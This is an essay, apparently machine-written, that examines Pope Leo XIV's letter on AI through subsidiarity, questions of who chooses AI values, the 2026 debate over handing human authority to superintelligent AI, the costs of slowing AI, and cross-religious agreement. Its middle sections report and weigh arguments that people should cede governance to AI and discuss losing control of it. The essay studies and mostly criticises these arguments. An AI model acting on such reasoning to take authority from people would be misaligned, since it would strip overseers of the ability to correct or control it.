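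Small differences in growth also compound. Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent a year if companies deploy AI as they like, and by 2 per cent if the government taxes AI profits heavily and makes companies wait for safety and labour checks. After 30 years the first economy is 2.43 times its present size and the second 1.81 times, about a quarter smaller. The poorest fifth are better off in the slower economy only if their share of income is at least 34 per cent larger there, such as 6.7 per cent instead of 5. That is possible, since the poorest fifth receive about 5 per cent of income in the United States and around 9 per cent in Denmark. But after 60 years their share would have to be about 80 per cent larger, and eventually no redistribution could compensate for the slower growth.

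The popes are closer to this than their critics sometimes suppose. Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists, and in 1991 John Paul II called the free market the most efficient way to meet many needs, though not the needs of people who can't pay. The universal destination of goods is compatible with taxes, cheap licences for poor countries and a public fund, and it doesn't require governments to own AI companies.

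Past growth also reached the poor mainly through wages, because employers needed their work. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) accepts that AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, but he explores an unlikely and very damaging outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. If employers stopped needing most people's labour, the record since 1990 would be a poor guide to the future. The free-market objection is therefore strong against slowing AI down in general, since people die when a cancer drug arrives a year late, but much weaker against sharing the proceeds.

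### Subsidiarity, against companies as well as states

Subsidiarity is the principle that higher bodies should support lower ones and not take over what the lower ones can do themselves. *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) traces it to Catholic social teaching and to a similar idea among Dutch Calvinists, and notes that it appeals to the left as a defence of participation and self-determination. Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement in 1931, when Mussolini's government was absorbing Italy's unions and youth clubs. In paragraphs 68 to 72, Leo XIV also invokes the principle against companies.

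Teachers, for example, may want an AI tutor to explain evolution, correct dialect or handle swearing in a way that suits their pupils, but the supplier has one setting for the whole world. The teachers have lost that decision, even though no minister took it from them. They may also know things that the supplier doesn't. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the political scientist James Scott, who found that grand central schemes fail when they suppress local practical knowledge.

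Theologians who discussed software design in *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) wanted communities to be able to adapt AI tools to their own needs. They also recognised a top-down side to subsidiarity, in which technology companies have the power and the responsibility to limit harmful capabilities. I think this is partly right, since a school can't retrain a model. But companies answer to shareholders, not to schools, so a public body would still have to hold them to that responsibility.

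Garrido Merchán (2026), in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, proposes to separate supplying resources for AI from controlling it. Firms and governments could contribute money, chips or data to a shared system, but its participants would set its purposes on equal terms. He proves that contributors in such a system can't buy control through votes or profits. He also concedes that a dominant supplier could threaten to withdraw what it provides, and that it may not be possible at present to find enough alternative chip makers. This is a large concession, because a supplier could use that threat to control the system without a vote.

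### Who chooses an AI system's values

Developers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act on the values and goals they intend. Leo XIV argues in paragraph 107 that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values.

His argument applies even if the engineering is perfect. Suppose a committee of 12 decides how a model should answer questions about abortion, strikes and disciplining children, and the model answers exactly as they intended. If 500 million people consult the model, the committee has more influence over them than any newspaper editor has had, and they can't vote the committee out. Better alignment makes the committee more powerful, because the model follows the committee's wishes more closely.

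*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for not leaving such choices to experts. Experts may choose badly, for instance by making inequality worse, and even if they choose well, it may be wrong for them to impose values on others. Leo's objection in paragraph 107 depends on the second reason, because a wise enough committee would overcome the first.

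Developers can reasonably reply that somebody has to choose, because a model that nobody deliberately shapes still picks up values from its training data and from the people who rate its answers. Refusing to discuss abortion is also a choice. Companies can publish their written norms for models, for outsiders to criticise, and they can ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The public's rules overlapped with the company's own by about half.

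So public input is feasible, and it changes the answer. But the organisers decided whom to ask, and people in other countries had no part in it. The company decided what to do with the replies and was free to ignore them, so it did not give up any power by consulting people.

Leo's position is more plausible as a demand for wide participation within fixed limits, like those of a democratic constitution, than as a call for a simple vote. A majority might choose values that degrade a minority, and the Church holds that no majority may take away anyone's dignity. Communities could adapt their models a good deal within such limits, but people would still have to agree on where the limits lie.

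### A central regulator or a global treaty

Subsidiarity can seem to support either side of the argument about regulating AI. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) makes the decentralist case that the power to regulate AI must rest with the people and the communities that represent them, and that US federal agencies may not force states to adopt particular systems. OpenAI, by contrast, argues that technical work inside individual labs will not be enough, and that developers need shared standards on when to slow down or stop.

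Much of the conflict goes away if one asks which is the lowest body that can do each task. A city can decide whether to buy housing software, check its errors and hear appeals. But it can't stop a model trained abroad from helping criminals hack its hospitals, and few national governments could do so alone. A lab that pauses by itself may fall behind. Pope John XXIII reasoned similarly in 1963, when he called for a worldwide public authority to deal with problems too large for any state and said that subsidiarity should govern its relations with states. A treaty limiting dangerous capabilities would fit that model, but one dictating which AI tutor schools use would not.

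Subsidiarity also bears on who makes the shared rules. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. If companies alone wrote and policed such an agreement, it would solve the problem of competition by leaving a few firms to govern everyone else.

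The higher body usually decides whether the lower ones have failed, even though it has an interest in the answer. The European Union addresses this by requiring the European Commission to review a proposed law if a third of national parliaments object that it belongs at national level. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, over a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal but denied that it had breached subsidiarity.

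### If an AI governed better than people

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should let AI make decisions that governments and citizens now make. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios report that brought the dispute to a head, Mills (2026) writes that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. People who hold this view compare it with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They argue that if AI were demonstrably better than anyone at curing disease and preventing disasters, keeping control from it would likewise be irrational or even unethical.

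Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. Mills also reported his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He distinguished governing a society from completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it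 drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software. He would accept limits on AI that builds its own successors, and slower deployment where people need time to adapt to job losses. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

His rivals give a different account of what is at stake. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He wants AI that gives everyone more agency, and rejects the idea that the "default path" is inevitable. Altman, like Amodei, called a handover a "terrible idea". Altman's colleague Dean Ball, speaking for himself, attacked what he sees as the industry's unspoken assumption that machines will replace people as the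 driving force of society, in a lecture that became *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He thinks people hold this assumption because it seems inevitable, not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). He admitted that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

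Observers disagree about Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since driving and diagnosis are tasks. The remark about distributing a society's resources fits badly, because that is much of what governments do, though he presented the idea only as one possibility.

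Subsidiarity lets a higher body step in when a lower one cannot do a job, not merely when someone else would do it better. So even if an AI made better decisions than people in almost every area, that alone would not justify handing those decisions to it. A restaurant may cook better than most parents, but it has no claim to take over family dinners. People also don't belong to an AI system in the way that citizens belong to the state that governs them.

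Keeping people in charge can still lead to more mistakes. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5 per cent of 200,000 benefit claims a year and an AI system would wrongly refuse 1 per cent. Keeping the officials then deprives 8,000 more households a year of money they are owed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) expects societies to face this choice over welfare benefits and even central banking. For benefit claims, the officials' involvement probably does not justify the extra wrongful refusals, provided that parliament still decides who qualifies and refused households can appeal to a person. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points to a precedent in administrative law, which limits what agencies may do even when they are more expert than the legislators and judges who oversee them.

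That precedent depends on overseers who can recognise bad work. Parliament can dismiss the head of a central bank because other economists can judge her decisions. If no human could tell whether an AI's budget was wise, parliament would keep the legal power to dismiss the AI but would never know when to use it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly argues that authority is legitimate when people grant it conditionally among relative equals, and that deference to a superintelligence would become blind. A majority might knowingly vote for such a system anyway, but people born later would have had no vote and could not undo the decision.

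Handing government to an AI is hardest to oppose if it would prevent a war in which millions die. Human dignity doesn't clearly forbid people to accept an AI's rule, because an AI that gave reasons, heard appeals and respected rights need not treat anyone merely as a means. The better objection is that governing themselves together is part of people's flourishing and of the common good. Giving that up would be a serious loss, but people accept serious losses to save lives. So the case against a handover is strong if the AI would govern somewhat better than people do, but much weaker if the only alternative is catastrophe.

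In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an AI developer in San Francisco who, roughly, doesn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but prefers that to everyone dying. His argument depends on his belief that nobody can now stop superintelligence. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. Mowshowitz, who thinks no lab has a workable plan for keeping control, also regards not building it as the alternative.

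## The argument that technological progress must serve human flourishing

Leo XIV, Amodei and Altman would all say that AI should serve people, and so would nearly anyone with something to sell. The agreement ends when somebody uses the claim to change or stop a product that works, makes money and breaks no law. Catholic writers have an argument for doing so, though they spread it over several documents. Its steps are roughly these:

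1. Persons are ends, and tools are means whose value depends on what they do for persons.
2. People build their choices into the tools they make, so tools are not neutral.
3. More power or efficiency is not by itself a gain for human beings.
4. Competition favours tools that bring power and profit, whether or not they are good for people.
5. So technological progress will not reliably serve people if they leave it to itself.
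6. People can sometimes do better by steering it or slowing it down.
7. Therefore they should judge progress by whether it makes life more human, and steer or slow it where necessary.

The popes argue for most of this, but they tend to assume that people can do better by intervening. Many of their best critics attack that assumption.

### Discovery for its own sake

In 1969 a US senator asked the physicist Robert Wilson whether the particle accelerator he was planning would help to defend the country. Wilson said it would not, "except to help make it worth defending". If he was right, an accelerator is worth having even if it has no medical use, and it seems odd to call it only a means to something else.

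Catholics can accommodate Wilson's view because they, like Finnis, count knowledge as part of living well. A physicist flourishes when she discovers a new particle, and so, in a small way, does a schoolboy who reads about it. Pure research therefore doesn't need a practical use to serve people.

A scientist may still object that she studies quarks because they are interesting, not because studying them is good for her. But if discovery has value apart from persons, then a computer's proof of a deep theorem makes the world better even if no person could ever follow it and the file sits unread on a server. Many mathematicians would say that such a proof lacks what they care about, which is people understanding the mathematics.

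Almost no one on either side thinks that discovery justifies treating people as expendable. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched about 400 Black men in Alabama live and die with untreated syphilis to learn how the disease progresses. Even someone who thinks that things other than people have value can agree that it was wrong to treat those men as research material.

### Whether tools are neutral

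Pope Leo writes in his letter that people should not regard technology in itself as hostile to humanity (paragraph 4). But he adds that it is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it (paragraph 9; see also paragraph 104). A commentator writing for the US Social Science Research Council says this point will be familiar to anyone who follows debates on AI ethics.

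The philosopher Joseph Pitt argued in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014) that it is a mistake to attribute values to objects, because values belong to people. In his view, someone who examines a bridge will find steel, stone and height, but no values. If the bridge harms anybody, the blame falls on the people who planned or misused it.

Pitt had in mind the famous bridges over Long Island's parkways. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner retold a story about Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads. Moses supposedly made the bridges too low for buses, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges questioned the story in 1999, partly because the law already banned buses from those roads.

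Winner's tomato harvester is a better example. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a row of tomatoes in one pass. It handled the fruit roughly, so breeders produced harder, less tasty tomatoes, and it cost so much that only large farms could buy one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although nobody had plotted against the small growers or misused the machine.

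The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek describes subtler effects of technology, such as those of ultrasound scans during pregnancy. A scan lets doctors treat the foetus as a patient and estimate its chance of having Down's syndrome. Because scans are available, parents who would once have waited for the birth now have a decision to make, and refusing the scan is also a decision.

Pitt could accept all this and still insist that a harvester contains no values. He would be right about who is to blame, and Leo seems to agree, since he traces a technology's character back to people. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a design can make some outcomes much more likely than others, even when everyone uses it as intended. Ranking software is the clearest example. A social media feed has to put some posts first, so its developers must choose a rule, such as date, popularity or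 what keeps people scrolling. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*, reports Leo's warning that algorithms are creating "a subtle form of domination" over who gets seen and heard. "Domination" is a strong word for sorting posts by date, but every feed needs some ordering rule.

### Having more and being more

In 1967 Paul VI distinguished between having more and being more, though he was not against possessions. He wrote that people want to do, know and have more *in order to* be more, and he was thinking of countries where many people had far too little. Leo takes up the distinction in paragraph 94, where he warns of "an increase in means without a growth in humanity" and of a society that values individuals mainly by the results they produce.

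Defenders of economic growth reply that having and being have largely gone together. Average global life expectancy was a little over 30 years in 1900 and is now above 70, and extreme poverty has fallen steeply. A girl who can go to school because a village water pump spares her from carrying buckets every morning has gained more than a possession. Telling people that material progress isn't everything is probably premature when they have had little of it.

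This is a good reason to presume that new technology will help people, but the same history includes inventions that worked well and did great harm. In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol, which let them build more powerful and efficient engines. The exhaust damaged children's brains for decades. Drivers couldn't see the damage, and much of it happened to children whose parents had no car. Governments gradually banned leaded petrol, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Growth continued without it. The long rise in health and income therefore happened partly because people rejected an efficient technology, so it isn't evidence that efficiency is enough.

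### The technocratic paradigm

Companies kept selling leaded petrol although doctors had warned against it from the start. Catholic critics of technology have usually attributed such behaviour to a habit of mind. In *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism*, Giraud cites the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who wrote in the 1940s that modern people were building a "civilization of the machines" in which obedience and irresponsibility would be the chief values.

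Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and philosopher, was less bitter and has had more influence on the popes. In letters from Lake Como in the 1920s, he compared a sailing boat, whose crew must work with wind and water, with an ocean liner, whose passengers can dine and sleep as if there were no sea. He felt the loss keenly but concluded that people had to accept the new age and make it human. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), he argued that people had acquired enormous power without learning how to use it well. Francis began a doctoral thesis on Guardini and quoted him repeatedly in *Laudato si'*.

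Francis's technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit decide everything, develops in stages. People learn to treat things as raw material that they can measure and control, which works very well in laboratories and factories. So they extend it to schools, hospitals and politics, where they start to neglect whatever they can't measure. After a while, anyone who wants to work differently finds it difficult. Leo describes the result in paragraph 92, where technology "becomes the standard by which everything is judged". The housing official who can see arrears and vacancy rates on her screen, but not whether a child has had to change schools again, is partway through this process.

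A sceptic may find this too sweeping. Engineers have different motives, and many went into medicine or clean energy to help people. It is also hard to say what evidence would show that a whole civilisation lacks a certain mentality.

Competition can produce much the same results without any special mentality. Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year if both spend six months testing a model before they release it. If only one tests, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $14 billion. If neither tests, they earn $7 billion each. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and each earns less than if both had tested. The executives may be thoughtful people who would all prefer that both companies take the time to test. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has conceded that competition and financial pressure shape what developers do,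 according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

Competition often serves people well when they can judge a product and buy from someone else. A baker who sells stale bread loses customers because they can tell it is stale and go to another shop. The applicants in the housing office can't judge the software or choose another, and they aren't the customers, because the city buys it. So the claim about competition is too broad. Companies have weak commercial reasons to look after people who can't judge a product, can't refuse it or aren't the ones paying for it.

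### Who could answer John Paul II's question

In *Redemptor Hominis*, John Paul II asked whether progress makes human life "more human" in every aspect. He granted that in many ways it plainly does, but he also asked whether people themselves were becoming more mature, more responsible, more open to others and readier to help the weakest. Leo returns to the question in paragraph 129 of his letter. In *Address by Anna Rowlands*, given at the letter's launch, the theologian Rowlands (2026) similarly called for measuring new technology by what it adds to social and ethical progress.

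"In every aspect" is far too strict a standard for a technology to meet. Washing machines freed women from a day of hard labour every week, but also emptied the wash-houses where they used to talk. Hardly anyone would give the machines up, and John Paul was surely not asking them to. His question is more useful as a list of things to look into, especially effects on character, which companies don't record in their accounts.

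The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek would have asked who is supposed to judge whether a technology serves human flourishing. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, who know their own circumstances and wants, and that no central authority can collect it. He also argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that freedom is worth little if people have it only when somebody can show in advance that they will use it well. For example, phone companies first thought of text messages as a minor extra, but deaf people took them up as a way to use a mobile phone at all. A board deciding in 1990 whether text messages would make life more human would probably not have foreseen this use.

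Subsidiarity gives the popes a partial answer, since parents, teachers and congregations can also ask John Paul's question about the phones in their own homes and classrooms. And Hayek accepted some regulation. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he allowed for rules that ban poisonous substances, limit working hours or require sanitation, provided that they apply to everyone and their benefits exceed their costs. A government can apply such rules without knowing what people want out of life, because it only has to know what seriously harms them.

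His argument does defeat one policy, requiring inventors to prove that a product will improve human life before they may sell it, because nobody could have proved that about the novel or the bicycle.

Waiting to see what a technology does makes it harder to change, as the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so many of them depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Cities that had rebuilt themselves around the car faced this problem when they wanted to undo it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct or reverse. For example, a city could try the housing software on 20 flats before it dismisses the caseworkers.

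### The lives lost by delay

A trial on 20 flats delays the benefits for everyone waiting for the other 280, and when the benefit is medical, people die during delays. In October 2023 the American investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle among the ideas that hold humanity back. He wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

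Andreessen judges technology by what it does for people, since he defends it on the ground that it makes them richer, healthier and freer. A few writers reject that standard. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped to found the movement called effective accelerationism, has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life. Other optimists are closer to the popes' position than their label suggests. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen by arguing that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He wanted people to favour inventions that help defenders, such as vaccines and secure software, over those that help attackers.

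Drug regulation shows that Andreessen is worried about a real problem. In 1981 the US Food and Drug Administration approved timolol for people who had survived a heart attack, and estimated that it would save at least 7,000 lives a year. Critics pointed out that European doctors had been prescribing similar drugs for years, and asked how many Americans had died in the meantime. Those patients' families never knew they had reason to complain. But the same agency had held back thalidomide in 1960, when its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. In countries that allowed the drug, thousands of children whose mothers had taken it were born with missing or malformed limbs, but very few such children were born in the United States.

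Simple arithmetic helps compare the two kinds of mistake. Suppose that delaying a technology by a year leads to *L* deaths it would have prevented, but the extra year of work reduces by *r* the probability of a disaster that would kill *N* people. The delay saves lives on balance if *r* × *N* is greater than *L*. If *L* is 500,000 and the disaster would kill a million people, the delay must lower its probability by more than 50 percentage points, which is very unlikely. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay must lower its probability by only slightly more than one in 16,000.

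So the argument from lost lives is powerful against delaying a tool that reads X-rays, but much weaker against delaying a system that could plausibly destroy humanity. An optimist can increase *L*, however. Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Bostrom went further in a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, which counted only the interests of people now alive. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worth it. That is a much higher threshold, but a year of good safety research might meet it while the risk is still large. Bostrom thought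 it often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The case for caution would be stronger if he had also counted future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing.

These sums count a death that someone causes and a death that someone fails to prevent as equally bad, as Andreessen does when he talks of murder. The German judges who protected the passengers of hijacked aircraft did not treat the two as equal. On their view, a company that releases a dangerous system is responsible for its victims in a way that a cautious regulator is not responsible for patients who might have lived. This gives regulators a reason to demand more evidence of safety than the arithmetic alone would justify, but they must still take those patients into account.

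In paragraph 106 Leo writes that asking for prudence, rigorous evaluation and "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" is not opposition to progress. He thinks the speed of technological change makes this more urgent. The headline of NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026) replaces "adopting" with "developing", which is a different proposal with much larger downsides. A hospital that tries a diagnostic system on two wards for three months has slowed adoption, and the patients on its other wards miss out on the system's benefits during the trial. A government that stops companies from training new models delays everything those models might have discovered.

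### Disarming AI

Leo is best known for saying that he wants to "disarm" AI. The word caused some confusion because he also opposes autonomous weapons, and the Vatican Observatory tried to clear this up by quoting his definition. In paragraph 110, he describes disarming AI as freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition, which he thinks is economic and cognitive as well as military. Companies and states, in his view, race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets in order to dominate one another. He also wants to discredit the belief that technical power gives anyone a right to govern, to free technology from monopolies, and to open it to debate among many cultures. He says he is not rejecting technology.

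America Magazine (2026) takes him to mean mainly strategies for protecting social life from runaway AI, while a writer in Commonweal takes him to mean freeing AI from its alignment with power and wealth. Both readings fit the text. The numbered argument so far concerns what a product does to people, and his idea extends it to relations between producers. An arms race between producers can be dangerous even if each product looks worth having by itself, and one company can't end the race by behaving well. In the example of the two AI companies, one that tests while its rival doesn't gives up $3 billion a year, and the rival releases an untested model anyway. To disarm, both have to stop racing at the same time, and each needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

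Leo's two aims, ending the race and ending monopoly, may conflict. A single company without rivals could spend two years on tests, but if it were broken into five, the new companies would be rushing to compete. Leo could answer that a monopolist faces no pressure to test either, and that common rules could bind five companies as well as one. But then the race would end because of the rules, and more open competition without them could easily make it worse.

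When he presented the letter, Leo XIV (2026) compared AI with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone and the common good. The comparison is encouraging in one way, because international inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, since anyone who obtains a copy of a model can hide it on a few disks. However, the large data centres where companies train the most powerful models are difficult to conceal. Caution about nuclear energy can also do harm. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany closed many of its reactors early and burned more coal to replace them. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

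### Whether the duty is to evaluate, regulate or slow down

The duty to evaluate technology by its effects on people rests on only two premises, that people matter and that a more powerful tool can leave them worse off. Andreessen himself evaluates AI this way when he counts the lives it could save, though he mostly considers the benefits. The duty applies to developers and buyers as well as governments, and it would exist even if every tool were neutral and every market worked.

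Anyone arguing for a duty to regulate must also show that the harm comes from the design or from competition, that the people affected cannot protect themselves, and that a general rule would do more good than harm. The housing software meets these conditions if the rule is modest, such as a right to reasons and an appeal. A chess app doesn't, because players who dislike it can delete it. Leo's call for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight is well justified for systems that rank, diagnose, police or employ people, and for systems that could endanger people who never use them.

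The requirement that technological progress serve human flourishing does not create a general duty to slow AI down. Slowing down is justified when the possible harm is very large or hard to reverse, the people who gain time will use it to reduce the danger, and rivals will not simply take over the work. *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, from the campaign group PauseAI, argues that the most advanced AI meets this standard, because companies are racing to build systems that they admit could be catastrophic, and the public has had no say. The argument is serious, but it depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can learn from a theory of human flourishing.

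Leo has moved somewhat toward the campaigners' position without joining them. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that he was discussing a pause long before September 2026, when several industry leaders called for a slowdown. Two Catholic specialists interviewed by Christian (2026), in *Experts*, thought those calls worth heeding. According to OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), Leo told journalists that he was not in "panic mode" and could sleep at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. At the end of October he wrote of a responsibility to guide, change and "when necessary, reject" applications of AI. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, also quotes his view that a reliable system which serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences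 nobody can foresee or control. A developer who accepted that ranking would hold back a system she could not control, even if it outperformed every competitor.

She would also lose customers to developers who did not accept it. On the same day, Leo told a gathering of AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press article *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

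## Whether different religions and secular humanists mean the same thing

Any international institution that put Leo's principles into practice would have to serve Muslims, Hindus, Confucians and atheists as well as Catholics. Commentators disagree about whether his case can appeal to all of them. Michael Haynes, in The European Conservative, calls *Magnifica humanitas* a blueprint for making society Christian again, and notes that Leo bases the common good "first and foremost" on a firm relationship with God. A commentary in Global Catholic grants that the theology is strong but argues that anyone who asks what it means to be human can follow the argument. Each is right about part of the letter, since an atheist can accept Leo's case against secret algorithms as it stands but not his claim that the common good depends first on a relationship with God.

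### The agreement of 1948

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain believed that people had already found a way round this problem. He recalled that supporters of fiercely opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of human rights. In the Catholic Herald's version, they explained that "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why". Maritain thought his own justification, natural law, was the only true one, but he didn't think this should stop him from signing the same list as people who believed the same of their own justifications.

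People often tell this story as an account of how the United Nations wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is misleading. It comes from discussions at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which sent out at least 150 questionnaires on the philosophy of human rights in 1947 and got about 60 replies. According to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), most members of the commission drafting the Declaration did not know the survey existed, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing UNESCO's report on it. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, considers it implausible that the survey showed human rights to be universal. The historian Samuel Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, writes that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration.

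The real drafters nevertheless arrived at something similar. In 1948 Brazil proposed that Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should describe people as created in the image of God. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, objected that his country had other traditions, and the governments left God out. They also dropped the words "by nature", which some delegates thought implied a particular theory too. Chang had earlier suggested adding the Confucian idea of *ren*, roughly an awareness of other people, and it entered the text as "conscience", which captures only part of its meaning.

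Forty-eight countries voted for the Declaration, none voted against and eight abstained. Saudi Arabia abstained after its delegate objected to the right to change one's religion and to equal rights in marriage. The delegate was disputing which rights people have, whereas Maritain's story implies that disputes begin when somebody asks why people have them.

### Two kinds of agreement

Rawls developed an idea close to Maritain's and called it an overlapping consensus. In such a consensus, people with incompatible religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic may defend religious freedom because God wants faith to be free, and an atheist because no official knows enough to choose other people's beliefs. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes Rawls's requirement that such principles be "political and not metaphysical". Rawls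 distinguished this consensus from a truce. Two sects that tolerate each other only because neither can win will fight again when one grows stronger, but people who have their own reasons for tolerance will keep to it.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) began with particular cases. Judges who disagree about justice still have to decide who wins, so they often agree on the result and a narrow reason for it without settling the deeper theory. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. People may all want to protect an endangered species, some because they feel a duty to nature, some because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and some because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein also saw that people can agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

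*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people could reach an overlapping consensus on principles for AI alone, without settling the nature of morality. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes making agreement easier still by starting with only negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right not to be killed or enslaved. More governments would probably agree to that list, but it leaves out education and health care, and so most of what Leo and Nussbaum mean by human development.

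Narrow agreements can work well because people can sign the same rule without discussing their reasons for it. For example, The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have joined the call for no automated system ever to make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Religion Watch's *On/File* reports that the Vatican brought together a varied group of thinkers for the Rome Declaration of July 2026, where a cardinal insisted that questions of life and death must stay under meaningful human control. The cardinal may want human control because machines have no conscience. A general may want it because of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

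### What a person is, and what people ask of AI

Protestants and Jews share the Catholic belief that God made human beings in his image. In *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), which the Southern Baptists' ethics commission organised, American evangelicals affirmed the equal worth of every human being and denied that technology should ever be assigned human dignity or moral agency.

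Jewish texts also teach that human beings are equal. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about the year 200, says that God began with a single human being so that nobody could boast of better ancestors, and that whoever destroys one life destroys a whole world. The Talmud tells of a sage who made an artificial man. Another sage spoke to it, and when it didn't answer, he told it to return to dust. A chatbot would have passed this test. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a creature could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer, and argued that it couldn't.

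The Qur'an states that God has honoured the children of Adam. Many Muslim jurists also reason from the aims of Islamic law, which the theologian al-Ghazali listed around 1100 as the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. A jurist can judge a technology by each aim. For example, a program that detects tumours protects life, and one that floods people with falsehoods damages the intellect.

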